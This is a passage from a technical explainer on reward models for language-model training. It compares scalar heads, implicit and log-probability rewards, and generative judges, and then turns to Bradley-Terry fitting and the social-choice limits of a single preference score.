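where η is the learning rate, g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The score rises if the new hidden state is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. With two-number hidden states of (1, 0) for the preferred response, (0, 1) for the rejected one and (0.9, 0.2) for the new one, the dot product is 0.7, so the new score goes up. The words of the new response affect the result only through its hidden state. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred response should gain as well.

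For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a position in the new response with a position in a training response. Each term multiplies the dot product of the hidden states just before the two positions by a coefficient ρ. For the preferred response,

ρ = [1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − (probability of the new token at the training position) − (probability of the training token at the new position) + (dot product of the two probability distributions)

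The terms for the rejected response have the same form and are subtracted. When the tokens match, ρ is positive, and similar contexts raise the reward as they would with a scalar head. When the tokens differ but either could plausibly replace the other, as with synonyms, ρ is often negative because making one more likely makes the other less likely.

Suppose the possible replies to a question are "yes", "certainly", "no" and "never", with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a person prefers "yes" to "no". The table gives the resulting changes in implicit reward for that question, up to a common positive factor.

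| Reply | From raising "yes" | From lowering "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| certainly | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" updates only the unembedding rows for those two words. The log-probabilities of "certainly" and "never" fall by the same amount, because the probabilities have to add up to one, so more comparisons of "yes" with "no" would not help the model to prefer "certainly" to "never". A scalar head instead receives the reply as input and scores the hidden state that follows it. The state after "certainly" probably resembles the state after "yes", so training that raises the score of "yes" would probably raise the score of "certainly" too.

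The paper's main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the hidden states are fixed, every response is a single token, no test response appeared as a response in training, both models can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is sufficiently small. Then both models learn to rank every training pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 throughout training, with ties counted as half.

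The scalar head's guarantee depends on the shortest weight vector that scores each preferred training response at least 1 above its rejected partner. After enough training, the scalar head correctly ranks every test pair that this vector ranks correctly. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for responses with new words unless the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones in a way that carries over to those words.

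Real responses contain many tokens and reuse common words, and training normally changes the hidden states too. The theorem therefore identifies a mechanism but does not show how much it matters in practice.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues trained every weight in the network in all their experiments. The simplest experiment used prompts from the Persona dataset that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The team wrote four replies that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". In every training pair, the preferred reply was one that agreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these replies perfectly, including on new prompts.

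On paraphrases, the scalar heads still scored 1.0, while the implicit rewards scored about 0.02. The models with implicit rewards had therefore learned to rank the paraphrases backwards, which is worse than the 0.5 in the theorem. The wording probably contributed, because both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response would be" and two of the four disagreeing replies used in training begin with "My". Training therefore lowered the probability of "My" as an opening, and the agreeing paraphrases would have lost reward at their first word. The analysis describes this kind of dependence on tokens, but the effect usually won't be this strong with ordinary paraphrases.

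The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback (general chat) and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH (mathematics problems). For the reward models trained on chat, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. Razin and colleagues call these changes token-level shifts, and use "domain shift" for a change of subject, such as from chat to mathematics or code.

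The margins in the table are average gaps between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy, scalar head | Accuracy, implicit reward | Margin, scalar head | Margin, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
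| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The scalar heads trained on chat were more accurate on the paraphrases for every model and seed, averaging 0.687 against 0.579. Their lead was smaller on the Spanish translations (0.662 against 0.612) and smallest on the French ones (0.645 against 0.616).

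These figures are weaker evidence for the mechanism than they appear. The scalar heads trained on chat lost 9 points of accuracy when the wording changed, while the implicit rewards lost only 4. Most of the scalar heads' lead already existed on the original test set. Razin and colleagues reply that the original test set is close to a token-level shift, since its responses are similar in kind to the training responses but worded differently. That is reasonable, but it means the chat results can't distinguish sensitivity to wording from a general disadvantage.

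The gap is much larger in mathematics, 0.988 to 0.515, but that row uses only one test set, the mathematics part of RewardBench. The team counts this set as a token-level shift because its subject is the same as in training, but its solutions could also differ from RewardMATH's in ways other than wording.

Under domain shift the ranking often reverses. After training on chat, implicit rewards reached an accuracy of 0.737 on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, while scalar heads were near chance at 0.513. Implicit rewards also led on code, 0.830 to 0.754, but the two tied on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues do not know why implicit rewards carry over better to some new subjects. When trained on mathematics, both kinds scored below chance on chat, with accuracies from 0.43 to 0.49.

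They also checked two other differences between the reward formulas, using the 8-billion-parameter model. The implicit reward depends on hidden states throughout the response, so they trained a scalar head on the average of those states. It also involves a reference model, so they trained a version that used only the policy's log-probability. Neither change altered the pattern. Once a policy has been trained on comparisons, its log-probability can therefore serve as a reward without a reference model, with roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the implicit reward.

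All of these training sets are very small by current standards. Skywork trained its scalar models on 26 million pairs, and with that much data far fewer wordings would be new. But the comparison favours a scalar head for scoring a policy during reinforcement learning, at least when the reward model's training data cover the same kinds of prompts. The policy keeps producing new wordings of familiar kinds of answer, and the scalar heads did better on these. Their wider margins also help, since Razin and colleagues proved earlier that rewards with little variation slow this kind of training. A scalar head also takes less compute, because the implicit reward needs a pass through both the trained model and the reference model.

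### Scoring a chain of thought by a known answer

Log-probability works better as a reward when the text being scored is a fixed answer that somebody else supplied. Many datasets pair each question x with a reference answer a*. A model can write a chain of thought z, meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer, and receive as its reward

log π(a* | x, z)

which is how strongly the reasoning leads the model to expect the right answer. Most of the earlier objections lose their force. Every chain for a question is scored on the same answer, so length and unusual wording affect all the chains alike, and how expected the answer has become is exactly what one wants to know.

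If one chain gives the reference answer a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.05, their rewards are −0.51 and −3.00. Training compares each chain with the others for the same question, so with only these two samples the first gets a weight of +2.48 and the second −2.48. A single pass over the reference answer gives the reward, so the model doesn't have to write its own answer and no program has to check one.

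The reward depends on the weights being trained, so the update has two parts:

log π(a* | x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z)

where ∇ denotes the direction in which to change the weights. The first part makes helpful chains more probable. The second is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, with the chain in place. If every chain gives the answer the same log-probability, the comparison between chains comes out at zero and only the supervised part remains.

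VeriFree uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward, rather than its logarithm. This probability is the chance that an answer sampled after the chain would match the reference exactly. The reward works for short answers but gives almost no learning signal for long ones. For example, a 200-token proof with an average log-probability of −1.29 per token has a total log-probability of −258, which is a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². A chain that raised the average to −1.19 would make the proof nearly 500 million times more probable. The log-probability reward would increase by 20, but the probability reward would still be practically zero.

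*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table shows results for two of the paper's four combinations of model and mathematics dataset. Greedy accuracy is measured on answers generated by always taking the most probable token, and sampled accuracy on answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the reference answer's tokens higher probability, and its best possible value is 1.

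| Model and dataset | Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, MATH | Reward for a correct answer | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.2, MATH | Probability reward | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2, MATH | Log-probability reward | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2, MATH | Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | Reward for a correct answer | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
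| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | Probability reward | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | Log-probability reward | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | Supervised, no reasoning | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

All three rewards lead to similar greedy accuracy, far above supervised training on bare answers. In the Qwen results, the log-probability reward is slightly behind the ordinary one, and each figure averages only two runs, so the paper's claim that every likelihood-based reward beat the ordinary one in this setting is too strong.

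Sampled accuracy is much lower with the log-probability reward. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.59 adds only 0.17. Training therefore spreads some probability over every plausible answer, which improves perplexity but makes a sampled answer more likely to be wrong.

The team also trained on mathematical proofs and general instructions, whose reference answers are long. Llama's perplexity on proofs stayed at 3.62 with the probability reward but fell to 3.04 with the log-probability reward, the same as with supervised training. However, the log-probability reward also shortened the chains of thought from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, so the model had almost stopped reasoning and the method had become supervised training. Matching supervised training on these tasks is therefore little evidence in favour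 of reinforcement learning. The team also measured only the likelihood of the reference answer and did not separately test whether the models' own proofs were any good.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models, in which longer chains of thought went with lower log-probabilities for the reference answer. Penalising short chains or strengthening the KL penalty kept the reasoning longer but made the results worse. When they first trained the model to answer with a chain of thought present, the chains that remained were 100 to 200 tokens long, but the model still did no better than with supervised training. They note that another team, using a related reward and training about ten times as long, eventually beat supervised training on long answers, so the collapse may be partly due to too little training.

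Using the model's own probabilities as the reward also has drawbacks. It assumes that a capable model is consistent enough to evaluate its own output, as *DARL* (2026) describes, and it still favours one particular wording of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) tries to reduce this preference by having the model write its own answer, then measuring how likely the model would be to produce the reference answer given its own. If the reference is "0.5" and the model writes "1/2", an exact-match check gives no credit, but this reward can give some.

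## Scoring with verdict tokens and written judgements

A language model can also judge a response by answering a question about it. The developer puts the original prompt and the response into a new prompt, asks whether the response is good, and takes the model's probability of "Yes" as the score. The developer can also show the model two responses, labelled A and B, ask which is better, and take the probability of "A", or ask for a grade, such as a number from 1 to 5. Researchers call a model that judges in any of these ways a generative reward model.

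These scores measure the probability of a verdict, not of the response, so a long or unusually worded answer doesn't automatically score lower. The sensitivity to exact wording that Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards shouldn't carry over, because the verdict's probability, like a scalar head's score, depends only on the hidden state.

### The verdict as a scalar head

Write h for the hidden state after the question, and u_yes and u_no for the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to the two answers. Each logit is the dot product of its row with h, so

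logit("Yes") − logit("No") = u_yes · h − u_no · h = (u_yes − u_no) · h

The right-hand side multiplies the hidden state by one fixed row of weights, which is what a scalar head does. Suppose h is (1, 0.8), the "Yes" row is (2, 1) and the "No" row is (0.5, 1.5). The logits are 2.8 and 1.7, which differ by 1.1. Subtracting the "No" row from the "Yes" row first gives (1.5, −0.5), whose dot product with h is also 1.1. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the logistic function of this difference gives the probability of "Yes", here 0.75. In practice, other tokens get some of the probability, but training on verdicts leaves them very little.

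Researchers usually list scalar and generative reward models as separate families, as Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) do in *Reward Auditor*. The two differ in their starting weights and in the hidden state they use, rather than in the last step of the calculation. A standard scalar head starts from random weights and uses the hidden state at the end of the response. A generative model's verdict is calculated with weights that already distinguish "Yes" from "No", using the hidden state after a question about what to assess. A generative model can therefore give usable verdicts without being trained to judge, whereas an untrained scalar head gives noise. It can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, which changes the hidden state used to calculate the verdict.

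*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "Yes" score as a way of training reward models. Earlier work had mostly prompted ordinary models to judge, without training them to do so. The paper's models check solutions to reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics. Each training example contains a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the ordinary next-token loss trains the model to give the right verdict. The conventional verifier in the paper's comparison applies the logistic function to the logit of one reserved token, so it also relies on a single row of the output layer.

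As the algebra suggests, the direct "Yes" score did about as well as the conventional verifier, or slightly better. The small lead may come from the generative model's additional training in writing correct solutions, which improved its verdicts.

### Choosing between two responses

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, point out that training a model to answer "A" or "B" amounts to using the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of scores. If d is the logit of the right label minus the logit of the wrong one, the loss is −log σ(d). They add label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the right label at 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss becomes

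−log σ(d) + ε · d

With their setting of ε = 0.1, the loss on a single pair is lowest at d = 2.2, where the right label has a probability of 0.9, and rises as d grows further.

A scalar model scores each response separately, and preferences come from the difference between scores, so they always form a consistent ranking. A pairwise judge reads both responses together, so it can compare them detail by detail, but it may also prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

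Wang, Gan and colleagues compared the two designs by training both from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same preference dataset. The table shows each design's accuracy, in per cent, on held-out pairs from that dataset and on two outside benchmarks.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar head with an added next-token loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
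| "A" or "B" | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain scalar head is 2.5 points better than the plain A/B judge on familiar data and 5.9 points worse on RewardBench. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the differences are 3.0 and 6.0 points. The A/B judge has a different prompt and starting weights, and it takes both responses as input, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helps it generalise. The researchers think the harder training task discourages overfitting. Adding a next-token loss closes over half the RewardBench gap for the larger scalar model but makes the smaller one worse.

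GRAM is an A/B judge with label smoothing and an extra training stage. Before it sees any preference labels, the model learns to write two different responses to each prompt. This stage needs no human judgements and reduces the number of labelled pairs needed later. After further training on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM reached an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on 92,000.

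A pairwise judge needs two responses to compare, so GRAM generates a reference response and compares the new response with it twice, once in each order. If the new response wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its reward is the average, 0.7. Swapping the order counteracts the tendency of many judges to favour a position. If the judge always picks the first response, the reward is 0.5, a tie. The reward also depends on the reference, since almost any response would beat a very weak one and get a reward close to 1.

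### Reading a grade

Suppose that a judge gives the following probabilities to the grades 1 to 5.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.70 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 4 | 3.87 |

The mean grade is the sum of each grade multiplied by its probability. The second response has a higher mean than the first, although both have the same most likely grade. Unlike the verdict difference, the mean isn't a linear function of the hidden state, because calculating it involves applying a softmax to five logits. But it is still a fixed function from one hidden state to one number.

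Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges with grades, pairwise scores and pairwise verdicts. Using the mean of the judge's probability distribution over answers beat using its most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o graded single responses from 1 to 9 without a written explanation, its accuracy on RewardBench was 88.0% with the mean and 84.0% with the most likely grade. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79.3% and 72.2%.

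Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean grade was higher for the right response in 72% of those ties. Since a tie earns half a point in this test, breaking them adds about 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, which tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. A finer scale doesn't eliminate ties. With grades from 1 to 99, the most likely grades still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

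Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution over grades usually beats taking a single grade. The best range of grades varied by judge and dataset, so a developer has to find it by testing.

A separate problem with training a model to produce grades is that the loss ignores how far a wrong grade is from the correct one. Next-token training uses cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Suppose the correct grade is 4 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 is on grade 5 or on grade 1, although the mean grade is 4.4 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. A squared error on the mean would be 0.16 and 1.44. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this objection to grade tokens in *Think, then Score*. They add that reinforcement learning on sampled grades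 doesn't fix the problem, because it makes a bad grade less probable without indicating whether the grade should have been higher or lower. The model's initial training has probably taught it that 4 is close to 5, but the loss doesn't reinforce this.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models the reward as a probability distribution and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

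### Writing the reasons first

The largest gains in *Generative Verifiers* came from having the model check the solution in writing before giving its verdict. For grade-school mathematics, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote example checks using a reference solution, and the team kept those that reached the right verdict. The reference solution matters because a careless check still has an even chance of ending in the right "Yes" or "No".

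The trained model then writes its own checks. Any one of them may contain a mistake, so Zhang and colleagues usually sampled 32 and averaged the resulting probabilities. With v₁ to v_K for the written checks, the score is

r(x, y) = (1/K) · [P("Yes" | x, y, v₁) + … + P("Yes" | x, y, v_K)]

In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution gives the price of the pair as $8, but the correct price is $16. The conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the average score over written checks was 0.0015.

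The overall difference is smaller. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved when each verifier picks one of several solutions that a language model has written to each problem. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school mathematics.

| Subject | One attempt, no verifier | Conventional verifier | Written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
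| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 37.9% to 53.5% on abstract algebra, but most of that rise comes from using any kind of verifier. Written checks add 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder subjects.

On competition mathematics, written checks did as well choosing among about five solutions as the conventional verifier did choosing among 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. With 32 checks per solution, however, judging took far more computation, since it required about 160 written checks instead of 32 single passes through the network.

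Reasoning before grading doesn't help every judge. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked models to write a brief explanation before grading, accuracy usually fell. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 79.3% to 72.7%, and GPT-4o from 88.0% to 87.4%. After writing an explanation, the models put nearly all the probability on one grade. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades shrank from 0.103 to 0.039, so the mean added little information beyond the most likely grade. Three of the four judges were small models, and each wrote only one explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to check solutions and averaged over many checks, which restores some of the lost spread.

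### Combining quick and written judgements

Many pairs are easy to judge, and written reasoning on those is mostly wasted. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to judge with or without it. The model first answers "A" or "B" without reasoning. If the probabilities of the two answers are close and an unusual share of the probability falls on other tokens, the software adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model reasons in writing before it decides again. The researchers trained the quick verdict with supervised learning on pairs, then trained the reasoning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

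The table compares these modes with a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2. All the models start from Qwen3 8B, but the Skywork model was trained on 26 million pairs and the others on 20,000.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Written reasoning only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Hybrid | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
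| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar head | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

With the data held fixed, written reasoning adds 6.6 points on average. The hybrid achieves the full gain with 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. It saves 39% of tokens on RewardBench, where many pairs are easy, but only 6% on JudgeBench.

The scalar model scores within about a point of the hybrid without writing a judgement, but it needed over a thousand times as many training pairs. Language models had labelled most of those pairs, so some of the judging happened before training instead of each time the model scores a response. On RM-Bench, reasoning still leads by more than five points.

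Wu and colleagues also found that training the model to give quick verdicts first helps it judge with written reasoning. Without that stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score with written reasoning was 3.6 points lower.

The video reward model in *Think, then Score* combines the two in the opposite order. It writes an analysis of how well a generated video matches its prompt, and a scalar head then reads the hidden state at an extra token placed after the analysis. The head trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, so it avoids the problem with grade tokens. The team removes the analysis from some training examples to stop the head from relying on the text and ignoring the video.

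The comparisons use 22,000 pairs and Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that reads video as well as text. With the same training procedure, accuracy on held-out pairs was 58.8% for a scalar head with no analysis, 61.5% with an analysis, and 65.6% with the analysis removed at random. Reinforcement learning on the written analysis, alongside further training of the head, raised accuracy to 73.4%. A generative version that wrote its verdict as text reached 68.3%, despite additional training data. The gap between 58.8% and 73.4% overstates the value of reasoning, because the plain scalar head had only the first stage of training.

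### Cost, ties, reasons and rubrics

A scalar reward model needs one forward pass per score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives sizes for these models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. A direct "Yes" or a grade also takes one pass, with a few extra tokens for the question. Written reasoning takes much more compute because the model has to produce hundreds of tokens one after another. The number of judgements also depends on the method, and the table counts them for eight responses to one prompt.

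| Method | Judgements | Written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, "Yes" or grade | 8 | 0 |
| "A" or "B" against a reference, both orders | 16 | 0 |
| "A" or "B" for every pair, both orders | 56 | 0 |
| "Yes" after one written check | 8 | 8 |
| "Yes" averaged over 32 written checks | 256 | 256 |

Reinforcement learning repeats this computation for every prompt at every step. *IRPM* (2026) tries to avoid it by using pairwise labels to train a generative model that grades one response at a time. For each pair, the model writes several judgements of the preferred response and several of the rejected one, and its training reward depends on how the two groups of grades compare.

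The extra computation needed to compare pairs can be worthwhile for a strong judge. Without explanations, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it named the better of two responses and 88.0% when it graded each one. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 68.6% when comparing pairs, down from 79.3% when grading each response, so a small judge may do better with separate grades.

People often judge two responses equally good, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no outcome for a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that a scalar model trained with this loss often gives tied pairs sizeably different scores. Its remedy is a loss that includes the probability of a tie and draws the scores of tied pairs together. A generative judge can have "tie" as a third answer. Ties make the task harder for any design. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its reward model was 73.7% accurate when choosing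 between two outputs and 65.4% accurate when the human labels could also be ties.

Written reasons let a developer see what the judge noticed, such as the mistaken $8 in the streaming example. Jin and colleagues trained a reasoning model alongside their scalar one because they found the scalar scores too opaque. But even a plausible explanation may not be what produced the score. In *Think, then Score*, the scoring head learns to score videos even when the analysis is missing, so its score may disagree with the written analysis.

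A developer can give a generative judge a new rubric by editing its prompt. A scalar model also reads text, so it can take a rubric as input, but it needs training examples that teach it to follow one. Jin and colleagues put a written criterion before each pair and trained a scalar head on 69,000 such pairs, whose labels depended on the criterion. A capable general model can often follow a rubric without such examples.

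### From the judgement back to a number

Written criticism can't directly weight an update, so every design here produces a number. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends training with reference answers to subjects beyond mathematics and code, and uses the generative judge's confidence in its verdict as the reward.

Pairwise verdicts take an extra step to turn into scores. For agents that write software, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a judge compare attempts at the same task, then fits the Bradley-Terry scores, one per attempt, that best predict the verdicts. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, but a schedule like that of a chess tournament needs only 20 comparisons. The fit penalizes large scores because an attempt that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score.

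In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that outputs only text. It learns to rewrite a rejected response as the preferred one and to copy a preferred response unchanged. The trainer can't use this text directly, so they compare it with the original response and score each token 1, 0 or −1. In one version, they add these scores into a single reward for the whole response.

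They tested that version on dialogue summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training with an ordinary scalar head lengthened the average summary from 147 to 164, while training with the summed reward shortened it slightly to 144. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the starting model's and preferred the new ones 54% of the time with the scalar head and 78% with the summed reward, though both figures varied widely. Both methods gave the trainer one number per summary, so the improvement came from how the reward model had learned to produce that number.

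## What a single score leaves out

Giving each response one number assumes that a single scale can represent what people prefer. This assumption is weak if the numbers only have to rank the responses. If a person can compare any two responses, with ties allowed, and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then some set of numbers reproduces the ranking. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 300.

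RLHF needs more than a ranking, because a policy picks its response at random and training compares policies by their average score. Whether always writing B is better than writing A or C with equal probability depends on the distances between the three scores. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such averages represent a person's preferences among lotteries. Their theorem has four conditions:

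- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the person prefers.

If someone meets all four conditions, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the person always chooses the lottery with the higher expected utility. The person's preferences between lotteries determine the relative distances between those utilities. For example, if A has utility 1, C has utility 0, and the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C, then B has utility 0.75.

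Lambert and colleagues describe this theorem as justifying the designer's use of a reward function. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive and have many dimensions. This slightly overstates the problem, because only intransitivity directly contradicts one of the conditions. Having many dimensions doesn't make preferences inconsistent, since someone can weigh ten qualities against one another consistently.

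A more basic difficulty is that labellers never make choices between lotteries, which would show how strongly they prefer one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model instead calculates the gap between two responses' scores from how often people choose one over the other. If two answers differ only by a typo and 99% of people pick the clean one, the gap is 4.6. If one answer contains a dangerous error and only 70% of people pick the other, the gap is 0.85, although the error matters far more.

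Bradley-Terry also requires the odds to multiply, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. If people choose A over C only 75% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no three scores match all three percentages. The best fit predicts 66%, 66% and 79%.

### Cycles and ties

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The best fit makes each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Each response wins 60% of the time against one rival and 40% against the other, which adds up to 1.0, and equal scores give the same total by predicting 50% against each.

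The failure barely raises the loss, which is 0.693 for the equal scores and 0.673 for a model that predicts the true percentages. A developer who saw only the loss would probably conclude that the labels were noisy.

The result also depends on which pairs the labellers saw. If nobody compared A with C, the fit would put A 0.41 above B and B 0.41 above C, and would predict that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. More generally, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model scores each response relative to the others in its training data, so the scores change when the data come from a different policy.

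Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but groups can have them even when every member's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Equal scores can therefore mean that people find two responses equally good, that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, or that the responses belong to a cycle of preferences. The labelling form can also hide the difference. Lambert shows a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that has no middle option. On the eight-point scale, an indifferent labeller has to choose a label that looks like a weak preference.

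### Several qualities, several judges

For some summaries, Stiennon and colleagues also asked labellers to rate separate qualities from 1 to 7. In one Reddit post, the writer had forgotten to give one employer the schedule from another job and so had no shifts that week. The table shows the ratings of two poor summaries of this post.

| Summary | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
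| The post's title, copied | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| A supervised model's summary, with a wrong detail | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The less accurate summary has the higher overall rating, although the other two ratings are the same. The labeller may have valued something outside the three categories, or the ratings may be noisy. A reward model trained on overall preferences has to infer such trade-offs, and the developer can't later change how much accuracy counts without changing the labels or adding another score.

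Pooling different people's judgements adds a further trade-off. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the safer response. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. The term comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival a voter ranks below them.

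The proof relies on each response's predicted wins matching its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each response's score can take any value.

Suppose that three of five labellers rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

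| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Suppose three of five labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival head to head, but a reward model fitted to all the comparisons gives B the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The model predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. Without C in the data, A would score highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda's rule, which ranks options by their average win rate, as the reward model does here. The three labellers who favour A could also exploit the rule by falsely ranking B last, which would give A the highest average.

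Borda's rule also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the extra text and 20% gain 20. The average gain is 3.2, but the reward model scores the text lower because it loses 80% of comparisons. No method can reliably recover the average from such comparisons, because they don't record the sizes of the gains and losses. The researchers proved that the scores do rank responses by average utility when disagreement behaves like random error of the same kind for every response.

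These theorems treat responses as a fixed list of candidates. A language model can produce an enormous number of similar responses, and developers often collect new comparisons during training, so the match with voting is only approximate.

### Separate scores and distributions of scores

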